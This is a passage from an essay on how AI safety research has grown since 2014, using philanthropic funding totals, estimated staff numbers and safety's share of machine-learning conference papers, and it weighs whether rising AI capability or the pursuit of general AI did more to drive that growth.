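The figures to 2016 are Farquhar's. The range for 2020 is from the philosopher Toby Ord, as quoted in *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*. The last two figures are sums of the amounts in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). They may count some gifts twice, because some funders give to others on the list. The 2026 sum also includes $1 billion that its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, has allocated to catastrophic risks in general. Both sums leave out most of what governments and AI companies spend.

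Spending on AI grew at a similar rate. AI Impacts put investment in AI start-ups at about $5 billion in 2016, or roughly $760 for every dollar spent on safety. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts private AI investment in the United States alone at $285.9 billion in 2025, about $500 for every dollar from the philanthropic funders. The measures are too different to conclude much from the change from $760 to $500. On these figures, though, safety spending grew almost a hundredfold and remained a fraction of one per cent of AI investment. AI spending has kept rising, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) forecasts that AI investment in 2026 will exceed the annual output of one of the world's 30 largest economies.

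Staff numbers have grown more slowly than funding. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025 and another 500 on related subjects such as policy. The comparable total for 2022 was 400. A commenter who knew the field in 2015 thought at most 30 people were then researching the most extreme risks. The estimates rely on organisations' websites and some guesswork, and they probably miss people at large companies who work on safety part of the time. If there are tens of thousands of AI researchers, as Voss and Jovanović estimated, the 600 are at most about three per cent of them.

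Safety has gained the most ground in published research. In the study of three machine-learning conferences, safety's share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026, with one of the 2026 conferences still to come. The largest early jump was from 1.5 per cent in 2023 to 4.2 per cent in 2024. A language model classified the papers from their titles and summaries, and the boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is unclear.

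Other definitions of safety research give very different shares. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports a Georgetown University estimate that about two per cent of AI papers from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Strauss, Moure and colleagues counted 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 on generative AI, or 12 per cent, in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025). Only the conference study applies one definition year by year, so it is the best of the three for measuring growth.

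Most of this work now comes from the wider field. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers were linked to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. The study may have missed some links, but only hundreds of missed links would change the pattern. Concern about AI was largely confined to outsiders when the AAAI panel met, but it no longer is.

The share of companies' own research that goes to safety is much harder to establish. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify publications by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Safety's share appeared to be rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. Commenters pointed out that the count missed a separate Anthropic website for safety research. They also noted that the companies rarely publish work that makes their best models more capable, so counting publications overstates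 safety's share.

### What the comparison cannot separate

The growth in safety research since 2014 fits the argument that researchers study the dangers of general AI when general AI is a respectable goal. AI systems also became far more capable in those years, which gave researchers more to study and more reason to worry, and this rival explanation fits the growth equally well. Funding rose too, so researchers had more grants to apply for.

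Concern about safety also contributed to AI progress, because it helped to motivate the founding of OpenAI, whose models made AI more capable and drew in more investment. The decisions of a few donors also mattered. Coefficient Giving, which gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided nearly three-quarters of the 2025 total in Manifund's list. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, it appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the safety papers at the three conferences, and no other philanthropic funder appears in more than ten. If these donors had chosen another cause, safety research might have grown much more slowly, even with the same AI systems and the same general aims.

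The decade before 2012 is the best available test of whether general aims or capable systems did more to produce safety research. By 2008 DARPA was funding broader systems again and AGI researchers had their own conference, but machines still could not reliably recognise objects in photographs. If general aims were enough, safety research should have started to grow in those years. A few AGI researchers, including Legg, took the dangers seriously, but the whole field of AI safety was still spending less than $2 million a year in 2014. This suggests that capability mattered more. The evidence is weak, however, because DARPA wanted office assistants more than human-level machines, and the AGI researchers were too few and too poorly funded to show what a large field with general aims would have done.
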